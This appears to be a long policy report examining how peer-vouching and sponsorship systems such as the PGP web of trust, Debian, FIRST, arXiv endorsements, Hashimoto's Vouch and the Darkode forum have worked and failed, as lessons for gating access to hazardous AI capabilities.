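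Like Levien and Aiken's model, PGP separates two judgements that a plain vouch combines. A key's *validity* is whether it belongs to the person named on it. *Owner trust* is how far you rely on that person to check other people's keys. If you have checked Rosa's key yourself and Rosa has signed Tom's, GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, treats Rosa's key as valid but won't accept Tom's until you also record how much you trust Rosa to check keys. Her signature is enough if you trust her fully, but if you trust her only marginally, GnuPG by default also requires signatures from two more people you trust marginally. It also ignores chains longer than five steps.

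PGP users normally keep their owner trust settings, which record whom they consider a careful checker, private on their own computers. The public network shows only who has checked whom. Two strangers may therefore be linked by a long chain of signatures that neither would rely on.

### A small core among millions of keys

Levien and Aiken's figure of about 35% of keys with only one certifier covers only the well-connected part of the network. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) examined about 2.7 million keys from the public keyservers, which store keys and signatures for anyone to download. The largest set in which chains of signatures connected every key to every other contained about 45,000 keys, less than 2% of the total. Many of the other keys were probably abandoned or made as tests, so the share among active users must have been higher. Even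 so, most people who made a key never joined a network that could vouch for them.

PGP's software discouraged many people before they had to decide whom to trust. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve volunteers 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. A third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret without encrypting it. An AI developer could avoid most of these problems by letting members vouch through an ordinary web form, without handling keys.

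The difficulty of finding an endorser would be harder to avoid. Brian Smith, who became a Debian Maintainer, found nobody in central Texas to sign his key and had to wait for a conference, according to an exchange in *Look for keysign* (Kern, 2024). *Hello (again) Debian!* (Lind, 2026) describes first thinking about joining Debian in 1998, when an endorsement was hard to get because travel was difficult and video calls were rare. Lind became a developer in November 2026. Many other things delayed that application, but both applicants were competent people who had trouble finding an endorser. An outsider who knows nobody in a vouching network for biology would be in much the same position, and video calls would help only if some member were willing to get to know a stranger.

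### The flooding of the keyservers

The public keyservers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key without asking the owner. They copied new signatures to one another and had no way to delete them. In June 2019, attackers attached tens of thousands of worthless signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers. GnuPG could slow to a halt when importing one of these keys.

The attack worked because the software had to download and process the signatures before it could ignore them. The signatures didn't have to fool anybody, and a trust metric with honest seeds would have ignored them all. The theorems on trust metrics don't cover such an attack, because they assume that somebody can read the network.

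After the attack, a newer server, keys.openpgp.org, distributed keys without third-party signatures, and GnuPG began to ignore such signatures by default when it fetched keys from a server. This protected users but cut off the web of trust's main source of information. The news site LWN reports that the Linux kernel's developers had to build their own way to maintain their web of trust. A reader commenting on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) proposed that signers email their signatures to the key's owner, and that only the owner be able to publish them.

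A vouching network could adopt this rule, so that a vouch wouldn't count until the applicant accepted it. But members would have to be able to withdraw a vouch without the applicant's consent, in case they discovered that the applicant was dangerous.

### Where the web of trust is still in use

In December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". One reply named Debian's collection of developer keys, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Both projects have a definite membership and a central office that keeps the list of accepted keys. The use of signatures as evidence for admission decisions has lasted, but PGP's original plan, in which strangers around the world would work out for themselves whom to believe, has largely fallen out of use.

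The Linux kernel project turned to a web of trust after attackers broke into its main servers in 2011. Its administrators now assume that any server could be compromised and place their trust in developers instead, according to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*. But in the 2011 discussion *kernel.org status*, Jon Masters wrote that he had given up key-signing parties, where people gather to check one another's identities, because they were "mostly a show".

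Old signatures also lose their value when the cryptography behind them weakens. Kleine-König's *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* reports that many certifications in the kernel's network were made with SHA-1, a method for computing a short digest of a document. GnuPG no longer treats SHA-1 as secure, so the signers have to sign again even if they are as confident as ever. A developer that stored vouches in its own database would avoid this problem, though it should still check whether a ten-year-old vouch is out of date.

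The kernel's sponsors want a replacement, and LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* gives two reasons. First, a kernel developer needs signatures from two others, and one person maintains all the keys by hand, which would be too much work for tens of thousands of other projects. Second, the network is useful only if people can see who has signed for whom, and some have good reason to keep their relationships private. The second reason applies strongly to biology, where an intelligence service could use a public map of who has access to dangerous capabilities, and which colleagues can bring in others, to choose whom to befriend. An AI developer could keep the map secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether its metric admitted people correctly.

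The planned replacement uses digital credentials to prove that somebody is a real, unique person and has relationships with other members. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) proposed it for the kernel in the programme of an October conference. At an earlier event, the 200 attendees used a related app to make more than 650 connections in one day. This shows that the software is convenient, but a connection people can make between two talks is poor evidence that they know each other.

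### One person with several names

A PGP signature certifies the link between a name and a key, but nothing in PGP prevents a person from having several names or keys. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, objects more broadly that social trust networks, even when they work, don't stop one person from gradually collecting false identities by dealing with separate groups of real people. Someone could be known as one person to virologists in Berlin and as another to virologists in São Paulo, and both groups would vouch in good faith.

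It hardly matters for private email if one person has two PGP identities, because correspondents only need the right key for the identity they are writing to. It matters much more when vouches grant access to hazardous capabilities, because a person with two accounts can split a dangerous project between them so that neither looks suspicious, or keep using the second after losing the first. Vouches from long-standing colleagues don't rule out a second account, because those colleagues know only the identity they have worked with.

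Ford prefers a public gathering where each attendee receives one anonymous token, since nobody can be in two places at once. The tokens expire at the next gathering. This works for voting, where only the count matters, but access to a hazardous model depends partly on deterrence, which anonymity would remove. A passport check would complement vouching better for that purpose. Ford also thinks that networks of this kind invade privacy and exclude people if they are strict enough to work, and that objection would still apply.

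PGP's public web of trust failed mostly because few people used it. Most key owners had never joined the network when the flooding attack hit it. Careless signing probably did less damage, if only because so few people relied on strangers' signatures. The stakes for an ordinary user were also modest. If the software found no chain of signatures to a correspondent's key, the user could telephone the correspondent, and trusting the wrong key exposed the user's own messages and perhaps the correspondent's. By contrast, a developer that gives the wrong person access to a virus-design model endangers people who had no part in the decision.

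### How Debian admits developers

Debian is a much closer comparison because a Debian Developer with upload rights can put software into an operating system that runs on servers worldwide. A hostile developer could harm many strangers, although the upload would carry the developer's signature and others could inspect it. By contrast, a conversation with an AI model is normally visible only to the user and the company.

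Debian splits the vetting of an applicant among several people, so someone who deceives a key signer has passed only one of several checks. Members sign the applicant's key to confirm identity. According to Debian's *Applying to Become a Member*, an advocate must also say they believe the applicant can contribute successfully, and the advocate must be a developer who has worked with the applicant in recent months. The applicant must already have contributed for some time. An application manager then takes the applicant through the remaining steps, and Debian's Front Desk approves the key.

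Debian's network is small enough to resemble an early vouching network for AI access. *Learning from our keyring*, a set of slides by Wolf, lists 834 developers, 18 of them without upload rights, and 236 Debian Maintainers, who have more limited rights. According to the slides, when Debian retired keys that had become too short to be secure, it removed those of 252 developers and 35 maintainers who hadn't replaced them in time. Eighteen months later, 195 developer accounts still had a removed key. Some of those people had presumably lost interest years before, in which case the removal closed unused accounts that a thief might have taken over. Others may have wanted to continue but found no one to sign a new key.

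Until 2020, most applicants got their signatures by meeting developers in person, often at a key-signing party. *What defines an identity?* (Wolf 2014) describes one in Finland in 2005, where about 200 participants stood in a moving line with printed lists and passports so that everybody could check everybody else. It took about two hours, so each pair had roughly 36 seconds to inspect two passports, often of a kind they had never seen. Wolf writes that by the end nobody was checking anything, because each person trusted that somebody else would raise the alarm.

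### Krafft's unofficial identity card

A year later, Martin Krafft, an established Debian developer, tested this at a keysigning party on 19 May 2006, during Debian's conference in Oaxtepec, Mexico (*Debconf6 Keysigning Party*, 2006). Partway through, he remembered that he was carrying a card from the Transnational Republic, a group that issues identity cards although it isn't a state. The card showed his real name and photograph, and he began presenting it in place of his German one.

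A few days later, Krafft (2006) listed the people who saw the card by their numbers on the printed list, 1 to 102 and 123 to 140. That is at most 120 people, since some may not have attended. About 10% noticed that the card was unofficial and asked about it. Krafft showed an official document to anyone who refused the card. He had tried the same thing at two earlier events, in Zurich and at the LinuxTag fair in 2005, with similar results.

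Krafft doesn't say how many people went on to sign. Wolf recalls that "many tens of people" agreed to at the party, but they may not all have signed afterwards. In the email thread that followed, *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys*, Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña (2006) objected that the 10% left out people like himself, who had quietly noted which keys not to sign. Krafft accepted the point, but replied that many people never get round to signing keys after a party, so counting the signatures would mislead in the other direction.

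Many of the people in the line also knew Krafft, which is a larger weakness in the test as a measure of how easily an impostor could get in. Wolf had known him for three years and could have signed his key correctly without seeing any card. A stranger with the same card might have met more suspicion. But if the 10% also holds for strangers, an impostor had a 90% chance of getting a signature from each person and a 99% chance of getting at least one from two people. Debian required only one at the time, according to *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005).

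If all 120 people were at the party, about twelve of them noticed something odd. A rule that stopped the process once the first few people raised questions would have caught Krafft early. Debian's rule instead counted signatures and kept no record of refusals, so the majority who noticed nothing outweighed them. A vouching network would correct this flaw by recording declined requests, as Renren did, although a rival could then harm an honest applicant with a false report.

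### What Debian did about it

Manoj Srivastava, the developer who denounced the test, publicly called on others to revoke their signatures on Krafft's key. Srivastava (2006) wrote in the thread that the party "was cracked", and in a later reply described Krafft's conduct as deception rather than good-faith participation. Srivastava routinely checked the photograph, name, age and expiry date on a document, but not whether it was genuine, because nobody could do that in a minute without instruments. As an example of the difficulty, Srivastava mentioned owning a sample card in the name of Donald Duck.

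Steve Langasek (2006) took the opposite view of who was at fault. He had apparently accepted the card but only vaguely remembered it, and he blamed fatigue or the rushed format. He thanked Krafft and planned to revoke nearly all of the signatures he had given on the basis of the party. He argued that forging a government document almost always carries a legal penalty, whereas printing a private card with a name and picture is legal. Someone who accepts private cards therefore makes an attack much less risky for the attacker, even if they could never spot a well-forged passport.

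When Krafft wrote, nobody had revoked a signature on his key, which is understandable in his case because the name on the key was correct. But the network still contained signatures from people who now knew they had checked badly, and correcting them depended on each signer's conscience. Langasek's plan would also have penalized honest participants for his own lapse, by withdrawing his signatures from those whose documents he couldn't remember.

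An identity check strict enough to stop an impostor would also exclude a genuine member whose name doesn't fit a government form. Fernández-Sanguino Peña had decided not to sign any key if the name on it differed by even one letter from the name in the owner's passport. Another developer replied that his government was apparently unable to print his name correctly, because its passport software treated every name as containing a space. His only photo cards with the correct name came from organisations with even less authority than the Transnational Republic, such as an Austrian caving society.

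Krafft drew a different lesson. He thought a signature should state familiarity with a person, whatever documents that person carries, and that the name on a member's birth certificate matters little to Debian as long as all of the member's actions trace back to the same individual. He also doubted that a legal name would help much against a developer who uploaded malicious code, since it wasn't clear which country's courts would act. His reasoning is less persuasive for hazardous AI access, because using a model to help release a pathogen is a serious crime almost anywhere, and the police will want a legal name.

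According to Wolf, Debian kept its traditional keysigning parties for a couple of years, with more care. It then changed to a format in which participants talk to fewer people for longer, so that they can remember who somebody is and what they do. Most participants still ask for identity documents. The new format makes the network less dense, but each signature means more. A developer designing a vouching scheme would be wise to accept the same tradeoff.

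### Debian's rules now

The pandemic forced a larger change. In April 2020, applicants still needed signatures from two members, or from one to become a Maintainer, and had to ask the Front Desk for help if they couldn't get them, according to the Debian Wiki's *Identification of the Applicant*. That August, Enrico Zini, one of the managers of Debian's member accounts, asked developers to consider signing for people they had never met in person. In *Keysigning in times of COVID-19*, Zini (2020) argued that working with somebody online for a long time would take an impostor much more effort than bringing a convincing fake document to a keysigning party. Zini would still have objected to members who signed for every stranger who asked by email.

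Debian has since added a second route. Debian's *Key consistency checks* allows several members to endorse a key instead of signing it, and the number required depends on the age and type of the endorsements. Debian accepts pseudonyms in some circumstances. The older instructions in Debian's *Step 2* still tell applicants to meet a member and show identification, so newcomers who read only that page may think they have to travel.

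This moves Debian from peer identity checks towards vouches in the fuller sense. In LWN's *Comments on "Key signing in the pandemic era"* (2020), one reader thought that trust comes from working with someone for weeks or months, which the new route takes into account, and that Debian was giving up a tie to legal identity it had probably never used. Another worried that a person with several identities could vote more than once in Debian's elections, where each member has one vote. A record of good work doesn't prevent this and may make it easier, since someone who has built one convincing identity has learned how to build the next.

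Zini's argument about effort holds against a lone impostor, but an organised group may be willing to do a year or two of useful programming. LF Decentralized Trust cites fear of such patience as a reason for replacing the kernel's system. Weighting endorsements by age is still better than counting them all equally. An AI developer could do this by giving less weight to an endorser who last worked with the applicant five years ago.

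Debian's system remains in use. Giraud (2026), in *New Debian Developers and Maintainers (September and October 2026)*, lists seven new developers and eight new maintainers in two months. The 2006 test exposed careless checking, but neither Krafft nor Wolf reports that an attacker exploited it, and the project went on admitting people under better rules. The system has probably lasted because of a lot of help from the other checks around the signatures. An applicant has to do months of visible work and satisfy an advocate and an application manager. These requirements would remain even if every signature were worthless, so an AI developer can't learn from Debian's record how well vouches would perform alone.

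### Advogato

Advogato used a far simpler process. Its trust metric turned the certificates members gave each other into ranks, from Apprentice to Master, without any reviewer. Certified members could post articles and comments and edit information about software projects. Levien reported more than 1,000 active members about 18 months after its launch. He concluded that people will take the trouble to certify others by hand if they expect to benefit.

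Levien called the scarcity of spam and deliberate provocation on Advogato strong anecdotal evidence that the metric worked. That seems about right for spam, but the scarcity is weak evidence that the metric could resist a determined attacker, because a spammer who met any obstacle could go to many easier sites. The site may also have attracted fewer troublemakers to begin with because its audience was small and specialised, and Levien had no similar site without a metric to compare it with.

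The seeds were a fixed list written into the software. Levien considered this a concern in principle but saw no problems in practice, and users felt little need to choose their own. That is mildly encouraging for a developer that wants to pick its own seeds, but members had little reason to fight over the choice when the reward was permission to post.

A lack of spam also doesn't show that members judged one another's skill correctly. Endorsers didn't have to justify a Master certificate and lost nothing if it was undeserved. Later research has mostly used Advogato's data to study the shape of its network. Viswanath and colleagues found it much less clustered than networks of physicists, so a metric that reached nearly all of Advogato's active members might do worse among scientists.

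Advogato has since closed. Levien's account covers its early life, so it doesn't explain why, but the site probably fell out of use because there were many newer places to discuss free software. No known attack brought it down. It also had the lowest stakes of the three, because a reader could ignore a bad post and a moderator could delete it, whereas a developer can't take back a working exploit once a model has written it.

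## Professional groups that admit members by sponsorship

Debian and Advogato admitted people who wanted to contribute to a shared project. Some professional groups use sponsorship to protect something more sensitive, such as the details of a break-in at a member's company. Members of these groups judge people in their own line of work, as endorsers would in a vouching network for AI access.

### Two sponsors and a site visit at FIRST

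FIRST is an association of hundreds of incident-response teams that share information that could help attackers if it leaked. Full members can use their status to apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier.

A team that wants to join FIRST must find two full members to sponsor it. The primary sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation (FIRST, 2023). FIRST recommends asking teams the candidate has worked with, or teams in the same industry or region. Its staff can help with introductions, so a sponsor may not know the candidate at first.

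The candidate then rates itself using SIM3, a standard model of how well organised a security team is. Eleven of the ratings count towards admission, including those for a mandate from management and a clear definition of whom the team serves. The primary sponsor checks the ratings during a site visit of about a day, which can take place by video but not by audio alone. The sponsor examines the candidate's organisation, systems and premises, discusses trust with the team, and judges whether the team has the values FIRST expects.

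Both sponsors then write letters of support, in which they can mention any doubts. FIRST's secretariat checks that the application is complete, a committee reviews it, and the secretariat sends it to a mailing list of all member teams. If somebody objects, the candidate and its sponsors must resolve the objection or the application fails. The board votes last. The process has 15 steps and takes about seven months. A rejected team can reapply if it and its sponsors can explain what has changed.

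FIRST's review by all members corrects a weakness in Debian's old keysigning parties. About a dozen people may have noticed Martin Krafft's unofficial identity card, but they could only withhold their own signatures. At FIRST, one of them could have held up the whole application. The review works only if some member knows something about the candidate. A front company founded last year might get no objections because nobody has heard of it.

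Sponsors are in an awkward position because they help the candidate with the application form and also assess the result. *FIRST Site Visit Requirements and Assessment* (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, 2020) told sponsors to establish facts but "not to investigate or judge". It also warned that a visit would not make a team trusted, because trust comes from working together over time. FIRST's 2023 process does ask sponsors to judge values, but most of what they inspect is still paperwork and organisation. A team run by a hostile intelligence service could also have an excellent charter, locked server rooms and a clear policy on confidential documents.

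FIRST also admits teams rather than individuals. The sponsors may meet all eight members of a team, but the team can hire a ninth the following month without asking them. Anthropic has the same problem when it lets an approved company add users, and accepting FIRST membership as evidence doesn't solve it.

The 15 steps include no penalty for sponsoring a bad candidate, but sponsors still have a reason to be careful because the new member will receive confidential information that they and their colleagues share. This incentive would be much weaker in a vouching network for AI. If a virologist vouches for someone who then causes an outbreak, the virologist is hardly more likely than anyone else to be infected. The developer would therefore have to create a penalty, such as revoking the virologist's own access.

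FIRST's process documents give the expected duration of each step but not the share of candidates that fail. Its best-known removals aren't evidence of how often sponsors misjudge candidates, because they had little to do with poor sponsorship. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Trusted Introducer, REN-ISAC and Ops-Trust

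Trusted Introducer does a similar job for incident-response teams in Europe, and Ruefle and colleagues drew on its accreditation programme for their guide. A new team needs the support of two established teams to get a basic listing. To reach certification, the highest level, it must pass an outside assessment based on SIM3. An AI developer could similarly accept colleagues' vouches for defensive security work but require an independent audit before allowing exploit development.

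REN-ISAC, which shares information about threats among universities and research networks, relies more on institutions. A university joins, and its management names the security staff who will represent it. Feldman and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for biological design tools. Both disadvantage capable people outside the member institutions.

Ops-Trust is the closest of these groups to peer vouching. It is a closed community of people who run and defend the internet's infrastructure, and it doesn't take applications. Members nominate and vouch for people they already work with. This largely avoids requests from strangers, but it also hides false refusals, because a good engineer whom nobody thinks to nominate wouldn't appear in even a complete record of Ops-Trust's decisions.

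Closed groups have little reason to publish their mistakes, and they may not know about all of them. If confidential information leaks from a mailing list with hundreds of readers, the group may be unable to tell which member passed it on. An AI developer has an advantage because it can log what each user asks a model to do.

### Who may endorse a new author on arXiv

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has far less to lose from a bad admission than FIRST. But it uses individual endorsers on a large scale, and it changed its rules in 2026 because the evidence it had relied on was getting weaker.

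An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the field during the past five years, not counting those less than three months old. In computer science the number is three, according to *Public ML Community Post*, a request for an endorsement on a public forum. A newcomer needs only one endorsement for each field. The requirement for earlier papers slows a chain of false accounts, even though relying on one endorsement looks as weak as the simplest trust metrics. A fake author who gets in today must post several papers and wait at least three months before endorsing the next fake author. This requirement slowed attackers more when a plausible paper took months to write.

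An arXiv endorser should either know the author or have seen the paper, and should check that the paper suits the field, but doesn't have to check that it is correct. arXiv also tells endorsers to refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the subject. Endorsers therefore mainly judge whether the paper is relevant and the author has some competence. They don't have to consider whether the author is honest, which would be the most important question in deciding who gets access to a virus-design model.

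Endorsers can also formally decline a request, which arXiv records as a negative vote. arXiv keeps both endorsements and refusals private, although an applicant can sometimes guess how an endorser responded. Recording refusals is a good way to capture information that a vouching network would otherwise miss, and keeping them private makes it easier for a supervisor to turn down a student. arXiv can suspend an endorser's right to endorse, but because endorsements are private, careless endorsing does little damage to an endorser's public reputation.

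### arXiv's rule changes in 2026

Until January 2026, most new arXiv authors didn't need an endorser because an email address from a reputable university or research institution was enough (Jones, 2026, *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*). Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field. The astronomer Ralph Wijers said the change was meant to limit a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

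Mathematicians can still get in automatically, but they need more than an institutional address. According to *Math Endorsement*, they must also have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. The co-author then serves as an endorser without filling in a form, and the joint paper is stronger evidence than a click on a link. Few people will put their name on a paper with somebody they have never dealt with, although a paper mill, which sells authorship of fabricated papers, can arrange joint authorship between strangers.

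arXiv has thus moved some way from checking affiliation towards vouching. The weakness of institutional email isn't peculiar to arXiv. Retraction Watch's *university email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025) describes identity thieves who pose as researchers in order to review papers. Two people who have studied the problem think the risk is greatest where authors suggest their own reviewers or where a conference recruits them through an open call.

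Applicants who choose their own endorsers can invent a colleague to vouch for them, much as authors who suggest their own reviewers can invent a reviewer. An AI developer should therefore check that the endorser is already a member and is using their own account. It would be even better for the developer to choose one of the endorsers itself, perhaps from the applicant's past co-authors.

Retraction Watch mentions one alternative, which is to add markers to ORCID, a register of researcher identifiers, to show that somebody has independently verified a person's employer or publications. In *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, the research institute Data & Society instead suggests sending all first submissions through co-authors or colleagues who can vouch for a paper's reasoning. Such an endorsement would be more informative than the one arXiv requires, but would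 also be more work for the endorser.

### Submissions after the change

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latest figure was a record, eight months after the new endorsement rule took effect, and those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The rule clearly didn't stop the flood, but that isn't strong evidence against vouching. It applied only to newcomers, and Boboris attributes much of the pressure to authors who each submit more papers than before. Somebody endorsed years ago could use AI to write ten papers a month without needing another endorsement.

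arXiv therefore added a limit on established members as well. From 1 October, nobody can make more than two submissions a month or have more than three active at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026) objects in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that volunteer moderators' spare time now determines how much science people can post. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a total of 42,000 new papers for October, about 4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily average hardly changed.

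An AI developer would face the same problem if its vouching network checked people only on entry. A vouch for someone who planned to test one company's software is weak evidence that the same person can be trusted to run a thousand automated agents six months later. The developer could set a usage limit for each person it admits and ask for a new vouch before raising that limit.

arXiv is in a good position to produce better evidence. It could take first-time authors who joined by email before 21 January and those who joined by endorsement afterwards, and compare how often moderators rejected their papers as fraudulent. AI tools improved over the same months, so arXiv would need to allow for that, perhaps by using rejections among established authors as a baseline. This would be close to a direct test of a colleague's vouch against proof of affiliation.

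### Asking strangers for an endorsement

People who know nobody on arXiv ask strangers to endorse them. *Public ML Community Post* includes the author's endorsement code for any qualified reader to use, and offers to share the draft and the data. In another request on the same forum, the sender describes the work as close to the potential endorser's, but left a placeholder where the endorser's paper should have been named. On a different machine-learning forum, at least four people asked for endorsements between August and early November 2026. None got a public reply, though some may have found an endorser privately.

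arXiv's rules make such requests fairly reasonable, because an endorser can read the paper instead of knowing the author. arXiv also shows which authors of a paper can endorse, which helps newcomers with no connections. It discourages people from emailing large numbers of endorsers at once, but someone who sends fifty separate messages needs only one careless recipient. If each recipient had a 5% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the sender would have about a 92% chance of success.

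Monperrus, a software researcher, gets many requests for arXiv endorsement and says that generative AI has increased the number. The *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* on his website requires applicants to have a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, submit a complete draft, and pass an AI system's review of that draft. Monperrus skims the paper himself but leaves the thorough assessment to the AI system.

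This is a sensible way for a busy person to help strangers, but it removes nearly everything that makes a vouch valuable. The endorser uses LinkedIn to check the applicant's identity and software to check the paper, and adds no personal knowledge of the applicant. An AI developer could run the same checks itself, more consistently. If members of its vouching network began to work this way, their vouches would look independent but would only repeat document checks. The developer could guard against this by asking endorsers how long they have known the applicant and what they have worked on together.

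Refusing strangers also has a drawback. *Open Letter* (2026) argues that arXiv's endorsement rule puts independent researchers at a structural disadvantage. According to the letter, an independent researcher disclosed a disability and asked arXiv for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that it could make no exceptions. The letter gives one side of a single dispute, so it can't show how common such cases are. Still, it proposes a useful remedy, which is to let authors without an endorser submit provisionally and give arXiv's own staff the authority to review their papers.

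A developer could adapt that remedy by giving applicants without endorsers a few tasks on a closed test system. For example, a security researcher might look for flaws in deliberately vulnerable software while the developer watched. This would demonstrate competence and give some evidence of conduct, without the researcher needing anyone to vouch for them.

### Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch

Open-source software projects have also had trouble with work that AI makes easy to produce. Outsiders contribute to these projects by proposing code changes, which the maintainers review. Writing a plausible change used to take enough skill and effort to discourage most people with nothing to offer, but now anyone can generate dozens. In response, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the infrastructure tool Terraform and the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026.

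Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, describes a tool that prevents people from contributing to a project until someone vouches for them. Existing contributors vouch for a newcomer by leaving a comment or typing a command, and they can block someone by denouncing them. Each project decides who deserves a vouch and how to judge them.

The tool keeps both kinds of decision in a plain text file. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists to check whether another project already trusts a newcomer. This spares good contributors from having to earn trust separately at each project, but it also means that other projects accept a careless vouch. If ten projects accept one another's lists, an impostor can apply to the one with the least careful maintainers and gain entry to the other nine.

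Shared denunciations carry the opposite risk, that a contributor who quarrels with one maintainer could lose access to projects where nobody has met them. Feldman and colleagues would limit their shared registry to objective grounds, but Vouch lets each project set its own.

Requiring vouches makes denunciations more effective. A banned user who returns under a new name can't contribute until somebody vouches for the new account, so the ban takes away whatever trust they had built up.

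Ghostty itself uses Vouch, although the tool is still experimental, according to its documentation. By 16 February, nine days after Hashimoto announced it, more than 3,000 people had bookmarked the code on GitHub and 45 had made their own copies, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. These numbers measure programmers' curiosity. A project could test Vouch better by using its own records to estimate whether maintainers spent less time on worthless submissions without losing good newcomers.

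A poor vouch does limited damage here because it only lets someone propose code, which the maintainers read before accepting. By contrast, nobody has to approve what a user does with an AI model's answer.

### Passports for genomic data

Human genome researchers need data from thousands of volunteers, some of whom an outsider could identify from their DNA. For the most sensitive data, a committee usually reviews each research project separately. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing such data, developed an intermediate level called *registered access*. Applicants identify themselves, agree to conditions on using the data, and state that they are genuine researchers, a claim their institutions normally support. Once registered, they can use any dataset at that level without a new review for each project.

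The Alliance's *passport* standard lets researchers carry this evidence from one data holder to another. A passport is a collection of digitally signed statements called visas. One visa might state that a person works at a certain university, another that they have accepted certain terms, and a third that a committee has approved their use of a particular dataset. The data holder checks the signatures and decides whether the visas are enough. Chew's KYR-Bio prototype applies much the same idea to biological AI tools.

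A visa can also record what kind of person made the statement, such as the researcher, a peer, or an official with authority to bind the institution. The standard therefore already covers both kinds of endorser that an AI developer might use. A developer could require an official to confirm that the applicant works at a university and a peer to confirm having worked with the applicant, and it could stop relying on either statement when it expired.

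In practice, registered access relies mainly on institutions to vouch for applicants. A university can confirm that it employs someone as a researcher without knowing whether that person will try to identify a volunteer. The person's promise to follow the conditions makes it easier to punish them for a breach, but it gives less protection against someone willing to lose a career, and volunteers can't make their genomes private again.

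### How the groups compare

| Group | Who may endorse | What the endorser inspects | What the endorser may lose | What limits growth | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Two full member teams | The candidate's organisation, systems, premises and values | Reputation and the secrecy of shared information | Sponsors' time, and a process of about seven months | Expected duration of each step |
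| arXiv | An author with enough recent papers in the field | The author's background or the paper's relevance | The right to endorse | Moderators' time more than endorsers' | Monthly submissions and support tickets |
| Vouch | Whoever the project chooses | Whatever the project chooses | Whatever the project decides | Very little, especially if projects share lists | Early interest in the software |
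| Genomic passports | Mostly institutions | Employment and status as a researcher | Data holders' confidence in the institution | The number of institutions that take part | A record of who made each statement |

FIRST's endorsers inspect the most, and its method would be the hardest to expand quickly. Suppose a developer starts with thirty seed members, requires two sponsors for each newcomer, and expects every member to sponsor two people a year. The network would double every year and take eight years to exceed 5,000 members. If each member sponsored ten people a year, it would take three years, but each would have to do a careful assessment about every five weeks on top of an ordinary job.

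arXiv and Vouch can grow much faster because their endorsers do less and other people catch many of the mistakes. Moderators can reject a paper from an endorsed author, and maintainers can reject code from a contributor with a vouch. A developer that wanted to copy their light checks would need some equivalent, such as holding back a finished exploit until a second member had approved the request. That delay might be acceptable for a planned break-in test but not for a hospital under attack.

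None of the outcome data in the table measures false admissions or false refusals. FIRST could report how many applications failed and why, and arXiv could report how often moderators later rejected papers from the authors each endorser had approved. The arXiv figure would be more useful to an AI developer, because it would show whether some endorsers consistently judge better than others. If they do, the developer could give more weight to vouches from sponsors with good records. If the differences are mostly luck, a good record would be a weak reason to let a sponsor bring in more people.

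## Cases in which trusted members were hostile

Outsiders mostly learn about hostile members of trusted groups from prosecutions, official inquiries and leaked records. Four well-documented cases come from a criminal forum, a small software project, a currency-trading network and an Army laboratory.

### Police inside Darkode

Darkode was an English-language forum where criminals traded malicious software and stolen data from 2008 until police closed it in July 2015. Its members had a strong reason to choose newcomers carefully, because admitting the wrong person could put them in prison. To them, police officers and security researchers were the hostile applicants, so the forum was a test of sponsorship against patient, well-funded opponents.

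According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Major Computer Hacking Forum Dismantled*, an existing member had to invite each newcomer to the hacking forum, and the newcomer then presented the skills or products they could offer. Lusthaus (2025) describes the rules in more detail in *The Cybercrime Industry*. One sponsor was enough, and each member could give two invitations. People who knew nobody could ask for an interview instead. Newcomers began at a level called Fresh Fish and needed further approval to rise.

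Even with a limit of two invitations, a single infiltrator could have brought in two accomplices. If every newcomer also got two invitations and used them the same way, five rounds would have added 62 hostile accounts.

Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017), in *Darkode*, used a leaked copy of the forum to study 344 applications. Four administrators had made 38% of the invitations. About 95% of the applications with a known outcome succeeded, and only 7% of the comments on them expressed distrust. Lusthaus plausibly suggests that so many succeeded because senior members had already chosen the applicants. If so, the public review added little to the sponsor's judgement. Holt and Dupont (2018), in *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community*, found that rejection depended on how members saw an applicant's involvement with hackers and criminal markets, which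 an undercover officer can build up on purpose.

The FBI had infiltrated Darkode within two years of the forum's launch. Milwaukee Magazine's *Dark Side* traces one undercover account to late 2009. The account never rose above Fresh Fish, the lowest level, but an agent used it to identify payment accounts that Daniel Placek, one of the forum's founders, had registered under his real name and address. Agents seized Placek's computer in 2010, and he cooperated with them for five years. The forum's levels gave little protection because even the lowest one let a newcomer deal with important members. An AI developer's tiers would have the same weakness if the lowest tier let a new member befriend the people who vouch for applicants to the highest.

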